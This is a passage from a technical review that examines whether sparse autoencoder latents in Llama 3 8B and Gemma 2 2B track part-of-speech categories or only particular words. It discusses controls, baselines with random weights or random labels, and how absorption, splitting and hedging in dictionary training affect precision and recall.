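| Adverb | open | 8,556 | 72 | 0.96 |
| Adjective | open | 11,489 | 81 | 0.94 |
| X (leftovers) | other | 331 | 82 | 0.73 |

At this layer, every closed class has a smaller group of latents than any open class. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to vocabulary. A few latents can cover a category with a handful of fixed forms, even if each responds to a particular word and none represents the category.

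Vocabulary size does not explain the order within the open and closed classes, however. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists 5,685 different nouns in GUM, counting all the forms of a word as one, and only 2,441 adjectives, yet the adjective group is more than twice as large as the noun group. It also lists 704 numerals, which 12 latents cover, and 15 auxiliaries, which 28 latents cover.

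Part of the explanation may be that the method adds latents in order of weight rather than looking for the smallest possible group. A latent can have a large weight because it identifies a few words very reliably, but it adds little coverage, so the method has to add more latents. A method that chose latents for their coverage could produce smaller groups and perhaps a different order.

The group for X, the tag for foreign words and tokens that fit no other tag, contains 82 latents for 331 training tokens, or about one for every four. Its coverage falls from at least 95% on the training text to 73% on the test text. Many of these latents probably respond to particular words or topics that happened to occur in the training text. Coverage of the common tags barely changes, so their groups don't just reflect the particular text used for training.

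Several latents can correspond to one part-of-speech tag for different reasons, and the number of latents does not show which reason applies. Gurnee and colleagues point out that when one neuron predicts a property badly and several together predict it well, the property may be a union of narrower ones. They suggest checking how often the neurons are active together. If each of 34 latents responded to a different kind of noun, such as people or places, only one or two would be active on any given noun. If many were active on the same noun, they would more likely represent different properties that nouns tend to share, such as being singular or following a determiner.

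### Predicting all the tags at once

The 17 groups contain 498 different latents. About 12% of these (60 latents) belong to more than one group, so the group sizes add up to 568. Bondielli and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only these 498 latents. In cross-validation, it had an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro F1 of 0.76. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual tags, so symbols count as much as nouns.

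A classifier that could use the whole dictionary did only slightly better, with an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.78, so less than half a percent of the dictionary contains nearly all the part-of-speech information that this kind of classifier can extract from it. The model's own activations at layer 30 gave 0.92 and 0.84, so the dictionary loses some of the information or makes it harder to use. Some of the accuracy comes from recognising particular words, and a control with random labels measures how much.

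The paper also reports a higher pair of scores for the 498 latents, 0.89 and 0.81, and describes them as results of training on one part of GUM and testing on another. But the table with these averages covers 177,410 tokens, while the test part has only about 26,000, estimated from GUM's average sentence length and the 1,464 sentences listed on Grew's *English GUM* page. The higher scores therefore seem to measure performance on text the classifier was trained on, and the cross-validated scores are a better guide. Even those may be slightly too high if Bondielli and colleagues chose the 498 latents using the whole training text, including the test folds.

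The detailed table is still useful for comparing tags. Thirteen of them have an F1 above 0.8, led by punctuation and coordinating conjunctions at 0.96. Subordinating conjunctions reach 0.75, interjections 0.52, symbols 0.49 and X 0.24. The classifier finds most words with the rare tags but also gives those tags to many other words. Only 14% of the words it labels X have that tag.

To check that the 498 latents were special, Bondielli and colleagues replaced half, three quarters, or all of them with randomly chosen latents. Accuracy fell to 0.69, 0.49, and 0.24 respectively. For comparison, labelling every word as a noun would give an accuracy of about 0.17.

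This test is easy to pass because most latents in such a large dictionary are rarely active. If 200 of the 131,072 latents were active on each token, a random set of 498 would average fewer than one active latent per token and have none on many tokens. The classifier could not tell those words apart, whatever the latents represented. A better control would replace each chosen latent with another that is active equally often. This would show whether the chosen latents are informative because of what they respond to or only because they are active more often.

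### How exclusive the groups are

A classifier can predict tags well even if no group of latents is exclusive to its tag, because it weighs many latents against one another. For example, a latent active on both nouns and verbs still helps identify nouns if another latent is active only on verbs and counts against "noun". Bondielli and colleagues tested how exclusive the groups were by dropping the weights and treating each group as a detector that predicts its tag whenever any of its latents is active.

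On short sentences built around 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk", these detectors had high recall (0.94) but low precision (0.19). Each word has only one correct tag, so dividing recall by precision gives the average number of groups active per word, about five.

On GUM's test text, the average distinctiveness score was 0.27, far above the chance level of about 0.06. Dividing a tag's coverage by its distinctiveness gives the average number of groups active on a word with that tag. This number is about 2.8 for determiners, adpositions and nouns, between 4.3 and 4.4 for pronouns, subordinating conjunctions and adverbs, and almost ten for interjections. If the test text has the same mix of tags as the training text, the overall average is 3.3 groups per word and the detectors' precision is about 0.29, so most of their predictions are wrong.

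Bondielli and colleagues calculate a tag's distinctiveness by counting which groups of latents are active on words with that tag. The score does not measure whether the tag's own group is also active on other words, although they describe a score of 1 as meaning that a tag's latents are active only on words with that tag. If the noun group were active on every word in the corpus and no other group were ever active on a noun, nouns would have a perfect score, but their group would be useless for finding them. Similarly, the score of 0.26 for coordinating conjunctions shows that other groups are often active on words like "and", but it does not show whether the four latents for conjunctions are active elsewhere. Finding that out would require measuring each group's precision.

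### Why high coverage is easy to reach

Coverage is high and precision is low partly because of how the groups are built. Suppose a latent is active on 70% of nouns and 40% of other words. About 17% of the words in GUM are nouns, so only about 26% of the words on which this latent is active are nouns. That is still above the 17% base rate, so a positive weight on the latent can help the noun probe. The probe can then correct the errors with negative weights on other latents. Coverage ignores those negative weights, so the errors remain.

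A latent like this also brings the search for a group to an early end, because it covers 70% of the nouns on its own. In general, if the latents in a group are active independently of one another, and latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of a tag's words, the group's coverage is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

A group needs 149 latents to reach 95% if each is active on 2% of the words, but only five if each is active on half of them. A small group can therefore mean that the dictionary represents a category compactly, or just that a few very active latents were near the top of the list. The noun group could be smaller than the adjective group for either reason. Publishing how often each latent is active on all words, alongside the size of each group, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

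The latents that respond to the start of the input also lower the precision. The probes may have selected them because some parts of speech often begin a sentence. If pronouns do so more than most words, a latent that is active on the first word is evidence for a pronoun, even though it is active whatever that word is.

The results for different sentence lengths suggest that this effect is large in the short test sentences. Two-word sentences like "I walk" activate 12.0 groups in total, according to the published precision and recall. Adding an adverb raises the total to 16.6, and adding punctuation raises it to 20.4. These later words cannot change the activations on "I" and "walk", so the adverb accounts for 4.6 groups and the punctuation mark for 3.8. If the verb activates about as many groups as the adverb, the opening "I" activates seven or eight, compared with an average of 4.3 for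 pronouns in the treebank.

In GUM, only about one word in 18 begins a sentence, so the effect on the overall scores should be smaller there. But it could still matter for tags that often appear at the start of a sentence. Interjections like "yeah" and "well" often open a sentence in conversation, which may be one reason so many groups are active on them.

The test sentences also provide some evidence for the groups. When Bondielli and colleagues added "loyal" to "There is a dog", more of the latents in the adjective group became active. Some were already active without an adjective, so a single active latent was poor evidence of one. The increase was more informative, and a detector that counted active latents, or summed their activations, might be considerably more precise than one that responds to any activation.

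### The same tags at other layers

The results so far come from one layer. Bondielli and colleagues repeated the main steps at layers 2 and 15, using each layer's own dictionary.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different latents in all groups | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Noun group | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Proper noun group | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Adposition group | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunction group | 7 | 51 | 17 |
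| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

They conclude that the choice of layer makes little difference. This is true of the total number of latents and of how well the latents predict the tags, with accuracy between 0.87 and 0.88. They also report a slight rise in macro F1, from 0.77 to 0.79 to 0.81, but the last figure seems to come from training text. Replacing it with the cross-validated 0.76 would remove the steady rise.

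Individual groups change much more. At layer 2, adpositions need 71 latents and nouns only 12, so the separation between open and closed classes at layer 30 does not hold throughout the model. The group for subordinating conjunctions grows from 7 latents to 51 and then shrinks to 17, although the words are the same at every layer. Group size therefore depends heavily on the dictionary and the layer, and ranking grammatical categories by group size at one layer gives only weak evidence about the categories themselves.

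The groups are also less exclusive at layer 2. If coverage there is about 95%, a distinctiveness of 0.15 means roughly six groups are active on a typical word, compared with about three at layer 15. The noun group may be small at layer 2 because it includes latents active on many kinds of words.

### Dense latents and broad classes of words

Latents of this kind also exist in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. Sun and colleagues studied this model using public dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer. They tested how well the Brown Corpus tags predicted when each dense latent was active.

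Most single categories, including verbs, articles, prepositions and conjunctions, were poor predictors of this, and merging all the function words into one category did not help much. Nouns and proper nouns together did better. The broad class of "meaningful words" (all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

A latent can have an AUC of 0.8 in this direction and still be inactive on most meaningful words. Meaningful words make up 44% of the tokens in GUM's training text. A latent active on 15% of all tokens, and only on meaningful words, would have an AUC of 0.83 but be inactive on two thirds of those words. Many of the latents that Sun and colleagues found are probably like this. They observed that the early layers have unusually many latents just above the 5% and 10% thresholds, most of them related to part of speech,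 but no such excess above 20%. In text like GUM, a latent active on under 20% of tokens could be active on less than half of the meaningful words.

The paper's examples also show that the boundary of the class is not exact. Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent's activation cannot be negative and a dictionary therefore needs two latents to represent both directions along a line in activation space. In one pair at layer 2, the first latent is active on words that carry much of the meaning. The second is active on function words such as "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns, which Sun and colleagues count as meaningful words. The pair seems to follow the linguistic distinction only approximately.

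To test whether these dense latents are a side effect of how sparse autoencoders are trained, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of all the dense latents from the model's activations at layer 25 and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had very few dense latents, but it still had many when they removed the directions of an equal number of other latents. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations. But layer 25 is at the end of the model, where other types of dense latent are common, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the part-of-speech latents in early layers.

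The weak results for single tags are compatible with the dominant weights that Bondielli and colleagues found for determiners and conjunctions. The weak results come from dense latents, and in GUM only nouns, punctuation and verbs are common enough, at more than 10% of tokens each, for a perfectly matching latent to be dense. Determiners make up 8% of tokens and coordinating conjunctions 3%, so Sun and colleagues would not have tested a latent that matched either tag perfectly. Their results rule out close matches to single tags among the dense latents they examined, but not among the thousands of less active ones.

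A latent for meaningful words could also explain why the noun group at layer 2 of Llama 3 8B has only 12 members. It would cover a large share of the nouns, so the search would need few latents to reach 95%. It would also be active on many verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which would lower the distinctiveness of those tags. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, so this is only a possibility. Counting how often each of the 12 latents is active on words other than nouns would test it directly.

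## Whether a latent tracks a category or only particular words

A latent can match a part-of-speech tag without representing a grammatical category. Suppose a latent is active on every "the" and nothing else, and "the" makes up half of the determiners in a text. The latent's precision for determiners is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, higher than either verb latent's in the earlier example. If "a" makes up another fifth of the determiners, adding a latent for "a" raises the F1 of the pair to 0.82. Neither latent would be active on "this" or "every".

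Word detectors like these are the main alternative explanation for the matches between latents and tags. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a large enough set of word detectors can match the tags even if no latent tracks a category.

### How well a word predicts its own tag

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* that 86% of word types (distinct word forms, however often each occurs) in the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank have only one tag. The rest are common words, so they account for 55% of the running text. "Back" can take six tags. But one tag is usually much more common than the others. For example, "a" is almost always a determiner and only occasionally the name of the letter.

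A tagger that ignores context and always guesses a word's most frequent tag is right on about 92% of tokens. Even if it tagged every unambiguous word correctly, it would have to be right on about 85% of the ambiguous ones to reach that figure. The best taggers reach about 97%, roughly the same as people.

A dictionary with one latent for each word and no others could do equally well, because a linear classifier would only need to give each latent a positive weight for its word's usual tag. An accuracy of around 90% on such text is therefore not evidence of grammatical latents. The 92% applies to newspaper text and the 45 Penn tags, and Bondielli and colleagues do not report the equivalent figure for GUM and the 17 UD tags.

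Guessing a word's most frequent label works less well when labels depend more on context, so parts of speech are an unusually easy target for latents that detect only particular words. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, also used a set of over 1,300 labels that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. For these labels, guessing the most frequent one for each word was right only 71.6% of the time.

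### How many latents respond to single words

Estimates of how common word detectors are vary widely with the definition. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that 76% of the latents in a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 were active on at least one token presented on its own. This criterion is loose, because a latent for all nouns would also be active on "dog" on its own. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies a much stricter criterion to GPT-2 Small, counting a latent only if a single word and its variants dominate the 20 tokens that activate it most strongly. Only 1.48% of latents qualified. But this criterion excludes a latent that responds equally to "the", "a" and "this", even though such a latent could still be tracking a list of words rather than a category.

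A search for latents that match a label may be especially likely to find ones that track only particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined latents that ranked highly in a search for reasoning-related latents. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 30% and 78% of them had over half of their total activation on just 30 tokens.

The same measure would be useful for nouns or verbs. If a supposed noun latent had most of its activation on 30 nouns, it would not cover the category. But the measure would not help with determiners, because 30 words include nearly all the common ones, so a perfect determiner latent would look just as concentrated as one that tracks only particular words.

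For open classes, there is already evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that each latent detects a single word. The 34 latents in the noun group cover 95% of the nouns in GUM, which has thousands of different nouns, so they cannot each detect only one. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues linked to meaningful words are also too active to detect a single word, since no English word makes up 10% of ordinary text. But a latent that responds to many words could still respond to each of them regardless of context.

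### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. They gave every word type a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. "The" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurs, and "drink" has the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to learn each word's label separately and can do no better than chance on words that were not in its training data.

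Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. They tested several probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using the Penn tags. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its success on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

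A high score on random labels shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but not that it did. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is simply to memorise each word's label.

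Words with the same real tag tend to have similar endings, meanings and typical neighbours, so a model's vectors for them are often similar. A probe can learn the tag of many such words at once, while it has to learn random labels one word at a time. It could therefore do much better on real tags than on random labels without using any context.

The control also works for single latents. A researcher could assign random labels many times and find the best latent for each random category. If a random category contains "the" and is as common as determiners are in the real data, the latent for "the" would have the same precision and recall for that category as for determiners, and so the same F1 of 0.67. A determiner latent is only interesting if its F1 is well above that.

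### What the controls show for Llama 3 8B

Bondielli and colleagues repeated their probing of Llama 3 8B's latents after assigning each word type a random UD tag. Accuracy was 0.54 and macro F1 was 0.42, compared with 0.88 and 0.78 for the real tags. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.97, but its table of baselines has 0.78, and only 0.78 fits the reported gap of 34 to 37 points.) They call the effect of word identity "not negligible" but conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

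Another of their baselines makes this conclusion hard to accept. They trained a probe on the model's embedding layer, where each token has the same vector in every sentence. Although this probe has no information about context, it also scored 0.88 and 0.78.

The table compares these results with those for ELMo. All figures are percentage accuracies of linear probes. The two models were tested with different tags and texts, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful. The untrained network in the first row has random weights and takes ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

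| Input to the probe | Real tags | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, embedding layer | 88 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B, latents at layer 30 | 88 | 54 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B, activations at layer 30 | 92 | not reported | not reported |

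Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on ELMo's layer 2 was barely more accurate than one on the untrained network at predicting real part-of-speech tags, but over ten points less accurate at predicting random labels. They inferred that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe must rely on something else to reach its high accuracy on real tags. The small gain on real tags therefore need not mean that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

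The same comparison could support Bondielli and colleagues. If the embedding layer scored far above 54% on random labels, the latents would be matching its accuracy on real tags with less access to word identity. If it also scored about 54%, the whole 34-point gap could arise without any context. The embedding layer's score on random labels, which is missing from the table, would therefore be more informative than the score they reported.

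The control supports a narrower claim than theirs. The latents carry some information shared by words with the same tag, and the probe does more than memorise an arbitrary list. But the embedding layer carries such information too, and these averages don't show that the latents distinguish a word's category in a particular sentence from its usual category.

They still might. Two probes can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. For example, the probe on the latents might be better at ambiguous words and worse at rare ones. The higher score for the activations at layer 30 suggests that the model contains useful contextual information at that layer, and some of it may survive in the dictionary. Comparing the two probes separately on ambiguous and unambiguous words would show whether it does.

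The penalty on the probe's weights may also have widened the gap. It discourages the probe from using many latents, but fitting random labels requires separate weights for thousands of words. The probe can predict real tags with fewer weights because one latent can help with many similar words. Running the control with weaker penalties would show how much of the 34 points comes from the probe rather than the latents.

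### Word forms and closed classes

Bondielli and colleagues attribute the small groups for closed classes mainly to vocabulary, so they warn against treating group size as direct evidence of abstraction. For example, the active share of the determiner group stays constant in test sentences where the determiner is always "the", and varies only in sentences that alternate between "a" or "an" and a plural noun with no determiner.

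The lack of variation with "the" is limited evidence because the test sentences differ mostly in the noun, which comes after the determiner. In Llama 3 8B, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the activations at "the" are identical in "I see the dog" and "I see the car". The latents would therefore be identical too, whether they tracked a word or a category. A better test would vary the determiner in a fixed position and also place the same determiner in different positions.

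The overlaps between groups are more persuasive. The group for subordinating conjunctions is often active on prepositions, and English uses several of the same words for both, such as "after" and "since". The verb group also overlaps with nouns on pairs like "to drink" and "the drink". Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the latents respond partly to spelling and shared word stems. This is plausible, but the groups overlap so widely that shared words can explain only part of the overlap.

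### Testing on words that played no part in the selection

Splitting the vocabulary as well as the text is a direct way to rule out latents that detect only particular words. A researcher would choose the best latents for a tag using half of the word types and score them on the other half. A latent that fires only on "dog", chosen because "dog" was in the first half, would score zero on the second, while a latent for nouns would keep most of its score.

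Bondielli and colleagues did not split the vocabulary between training and test texts, and most of the words in their test text also occur in the training text. High coverage on the test text is therefore weak evidence of coverage on new words.

For closed classes, the result would depend heavily on how the few common words were divided. It would be better to leave out one word at a time, for example by choosing a determiner latent without using any examples of "the" and then checking whether it is active on "the". For open classes, a latent for animals chosen because of "dog" would also be active on "cat", so the second half of the vocabulary should include nouns with very different meanings.

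Zhang and Bowman did something similar by shrinking the probe's training data. They compared how well probes could predict Penn tags from trained language models and from an untrained network with random weights. When the probes were trained on the full set of roughly 40,000 sentences, the untrained network was three points behind the best trained model. With 1% of the sentences, the untrained network fell below the baseline of guessing each word's most frequent tag, while the best trained model lost two points.

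Their explanation is that a probe on the untrained network memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes a lot of data. To check this, they trained probes to identify nearby words, and those on the untrained network did better than those on any trained model. Since so few sentences were enough for the probe on the trained model, that model must represent parts of speech in a way that many words share. But these probes used the model's whole activation vector. Selecting latents on 1% of GUM, then measuring their precision and recall on the rest, would extend the test to a dictionary.

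Invented words would be a stricter test still. The model can't have learned a usual tag for "blick", so if a noun latent activates on it in "She saw the blick", the latent must be using the context or the spelling. To exclude spelling, the researcher should avoid endings such as "-ness" and also test the same word as a verb ("They blick"). The tokenizer will probably split invented words, so it matters whether the latent is read at the first or last subword. Bondielli and colleagues could adapt their constructed sentences by replacing the nouns and verbs, which are all real words. Treebanks contain few invented words, so the labels would have to come from the design of the sentences.

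### The same word under two tags

Ambiguous words allow a test that needs only a treebank. Suppose "drink" occurs 50 times as a noun and 50 times as a verb. A latent for the word would be active on all 100, so its AUC for predicting the noun tag would be 0.5, or chance. A latent for nouns would be active only on the 50 nouns. The test's score would be the AUC averaged over many such words, which no set of context-free word detectors could raise above chance.

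A simpler version scores latents only on tokens whose tag is not the most frequent one for that word. Always guessing a word's most frequent tag gets every one of these tokens wrong. They make up less than a tenth of the tokens in ordinary text, so a latent can have an overall accuracy of 0.88 and still get nearly all of them wrong.

Bondielli and colleagues report that noun and verb latents overlap on words like "drink", but they do not give separate scores for ambiguous words. Computing those scores would be one of the easiest missing tests to run, because GUM has the necessary labels and Bondielli and colleagues have released the latent activations for every token.

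### Dictionaries for models with random weights

Word detectors can appear in a dictionary even if the language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of latents and use the descriptions to predict where each latent was active. For the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained original. The difference was larger for small models.

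The latents themselves were not alike. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on 1,024 different tokens has 10 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, so latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, entropy was usually lower and did not increase with depth, and latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

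A random network can produce word detectors because each token enters it as a fixed vector. The random weights transform this vector but do not erase it, so a dictionary can still recover the token. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the descriptions of the latents were hardly better than chance.

A latent for "the" is not evidence that a model has learned anything about determiners. Heap and colleagues did not compare their latents with treebank labels, but their results suggest that a dictionary for a random model would probably do well on determiners and coordinating conjunctions, where a few word detectors are enough. It would probably do much worse on nouns if limited to a few dozen latents.

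Their design would also help separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the later layers. One set of random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, and another had random embeddings as well. With trained embeddings, nouns may already have similar vectors, so a latent could respond to many of them without any learned processing of context. With random embeddings, the vectors for "dog" and "table" are unrelated. If latents matched the noun tag much better with trained embeddings than with random ones, the difference would come from the embeddings.

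Hewitt and Liang, like Zhang and Bowman, tested untrained networks on treebank labels, but with ordinary probes rather than sparse autoencoders. Their results show that the baseline can be high. With enough training data, a probe on an untrained network reached 96.3% on the Penn tags, compared with 92% from guessing each word's most frequent tag.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so training could change when a latent was active only by changing its threshold. This tests whether a good match depends on what the dictionary has learned, whereas randomising the language model tests whether it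 depends on what the model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues used probes with a single latent to predict properties such as sentiment, profession, news topic and programming language. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with random decoder directions had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. A dictionary with random encoder directions reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They attribute these results to the number of latents, since some among tens of thousands will match almost any concept by chance.

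The trained dictionaries were not good at these tasks either, so the small gap partly reflects how hard it is to predict such properties from one latent. Parts of speech might separate the two kinds of dictionary more clearly, but Korznikov and colleagues did not test them. They did train both kinds on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, the same number Bondielli and colleagues used. Repeating the search for part-of-speech groups on those dictionaries would show how small and how exclusive a group can be when its latents' directions are random.

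## How the training of the dictionary changes the match

Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model can differ greatly in how well their latents match a part-of-speech tag. Whoever trains a dictionary decides how many latents it has and how many of them are active on a typical token, and both choices affect precision and recall. A tag can therefore lack a matching latent even if the model represents the category cleanly.

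Suppose the activation vector contains a particular direction at every noun and at no other word. Ideally, one latent would pick out that direction. Training can instead split nouns among several narrower latents. It can also produce a noun latent that is inactive on some nouns because more specific latents are active on them instead (absorption), or one that mixes the noun direction with other properties that often accompany nouns (hedging). The table shows invented figures for a text of 10,000 tokens, 1,700 of them nouns.

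| Effect | Tokens on which the best noun latent is active | Precision | Recall | F1 | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all 1,700 nouns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Splitting | 500 nouns of one kind | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 | wide dictionaries |
| Absorption | 1,200 nouns, but not 500 that have their own latents | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | wide dictionaries |
| Hedging | 1,600 nouns and 600 other words | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.82 | narrow dictionaries |

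Absorption and hedging give almost the same F1 here, although absorption lowers only recall and hedging mostly lowers precision.

### Splitting

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe how a small dictionary may have one latent for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The general punctuation direction is still there, because every comma is a punctuation mark and the comma latent's direction can include it. Similarly, separate latents for people, places and tools could each include the noun direction, with no latent for nouns in general. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in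 the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measure splitting with k-sparse probes. If allowing one more latent raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. They studied spelling, and one of their dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had two latents for words that begin with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. They do not consider such a split necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify. A split between singular and plural nouns would be similarly harmless. It would improve the match with Penn, which tags them separately, but worsen the match with UD, which gives both the same tag.

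Splitting can also be finer than any tagset. Bhalla and colleagues searched the descriptions of latents in a public dictionary and listed more than 50 that activate specifically on the word "the". If these latents each cover different uses of "the", each has low recall for that word and even lower recall for determiners.

### Absorption

The sparsity penalty explains why a noun latent might be inactive on "dog". Suppose the activation vector at "dog" is the sum of a noun direction and a dog direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. If each direction has its own latent, both latents have an activation of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. The dog latent could instead point halfway between the two directions. It would reconstruct the whole vector by itself with an activation of √2, and the noun latent could stay at zero. The reconstruction is just as good but the penalty is only 1.41λ, so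 training favours this solution. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but this solution still helps because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the dictionary learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that one direction occurred only with another, as "dog" occurs only with "noun". The general latent became inactive whenever the specific one was active, and the specific latent's direction combined both directions.

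Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words that begin with S and had an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", which had its own latent. The "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using spelling information that the dictionary had moved into a latent for one word.

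Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues traced one case across dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was consistently active on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which now had its own latent. The original latent also doesn't match a single part of speech, since it covers a pronoun, a noun and a name.

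A word's first letter never changes, but its part of speech can depend on context, as with "drink", which can be a noun or a verb. A latent that activates on every use of "drink" could not include the noun direction without causing errors when "drink" is a verb. Absorption should therefore mainly affect words that are nearly always nouns, though it could also affect "drink" if the dictionary has a separate latent for its use as a noun. A noun latent in a wide dictionary could be inactive on "dog" and still correctly distinguish the two uses of "drink". Its overall recall would then understate how well it tracks the category.

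### Hedging

A narrow dictionary has the opposite problem. In their later paper, Chanin and colleagues show that a dictionary with too few latents to represent two correlated properties separately mixes them in one latent. This happens because the reconstruction term in the training objective squares the errors, so small errors on many tokens can add less to the loss than a large error on a few.

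Take a dictionary with a single latent and a model with two directions, one for nouns and one for plurals, where only nouns can be plural. Let $p_s$ be the share of tokens that are singular nouns and $p_p$ the share that are plural nouns. An earlier post by Chanin and colleagues derives the best mixture for this kind of hierarchy. If the latent's direction is the noun direction plus $r$ times the plural direction, their equation can take the form

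$$p_p\,r^2 + p_s\,r - p_p = 0$$

With 20% singular and 5% plural nouns, $r$ is 0.24. In an experiment with the same proportions, the trained latent also contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one. The equation gives $r = 0$ only if there are no plurals. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because adding the plural direction doesn't make the latent active on any more tokens.

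Mixing in the plural direction makes the latent more active on plurals but causes no false positives, since every plural in this example is a noun. Mixing in a property that nouns share with other words can cause false positives, which lower precision. For example, many nouns follow "the", but so do adjectives, as in "the loyal dog", so a noun latent that includes some of an "after the" direction may also be active on "loyal". Chanin and colleagues found that negative correlations cause hedging too. If nouns begin sentences less often than other words do, the latent may include a negative amount of a "start of sentence" direction and miss nouns in that position, which lowers its recall.

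To measure hedging in real dictionaries, they added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, trained it further, and measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along those of the new ones. They subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with a copy trained for equally long without new latents. Without hedging, adding latents should make no difference. Hedging was far greater in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

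Sun and colleagues linked some dense latents to nouns and proper nouns together, using dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. The model may treat nouns and proper nouns as one category, or the dictionary may have merged them because it had too few latents to represent them separately. Comparing dictionaries of several widths would help decide between these explanations.

### How sparsity affects precision and recall

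The number of active latents per token matters as well as the total number of latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that a dictionary mixes correlated directions if the number active per token is too low or too high. In the spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents, and the reverse in dictionaries with many. F1 was highest at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the best number varied by letter.

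Verb latents A and B from the earlier example could therefore come from two dictionaries for the same layer that differ only in sparsity. A researcher who found only latents like A might conclude that the model has no general category of verbs, while another who found only latents like B might conclude that its category is too broad, but both conclusions would reflect the dictionary's sparsity setting rather than the model.

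Bondielli and colleagues used one wide dictionary per layer, so splitting and absorption are more likely than hedging to have affected their results. Absorption could account for part of the noun group at layer 30. Their method adds latents to a group until it reaches 95% coverage, so the 34 latents in the noun group might include a general noun latent and others for the frequent nouns on which that latent is inactive. Repeating the analysis on a narrower dictionary would test this, since the group should shrink if absorption explains its size.

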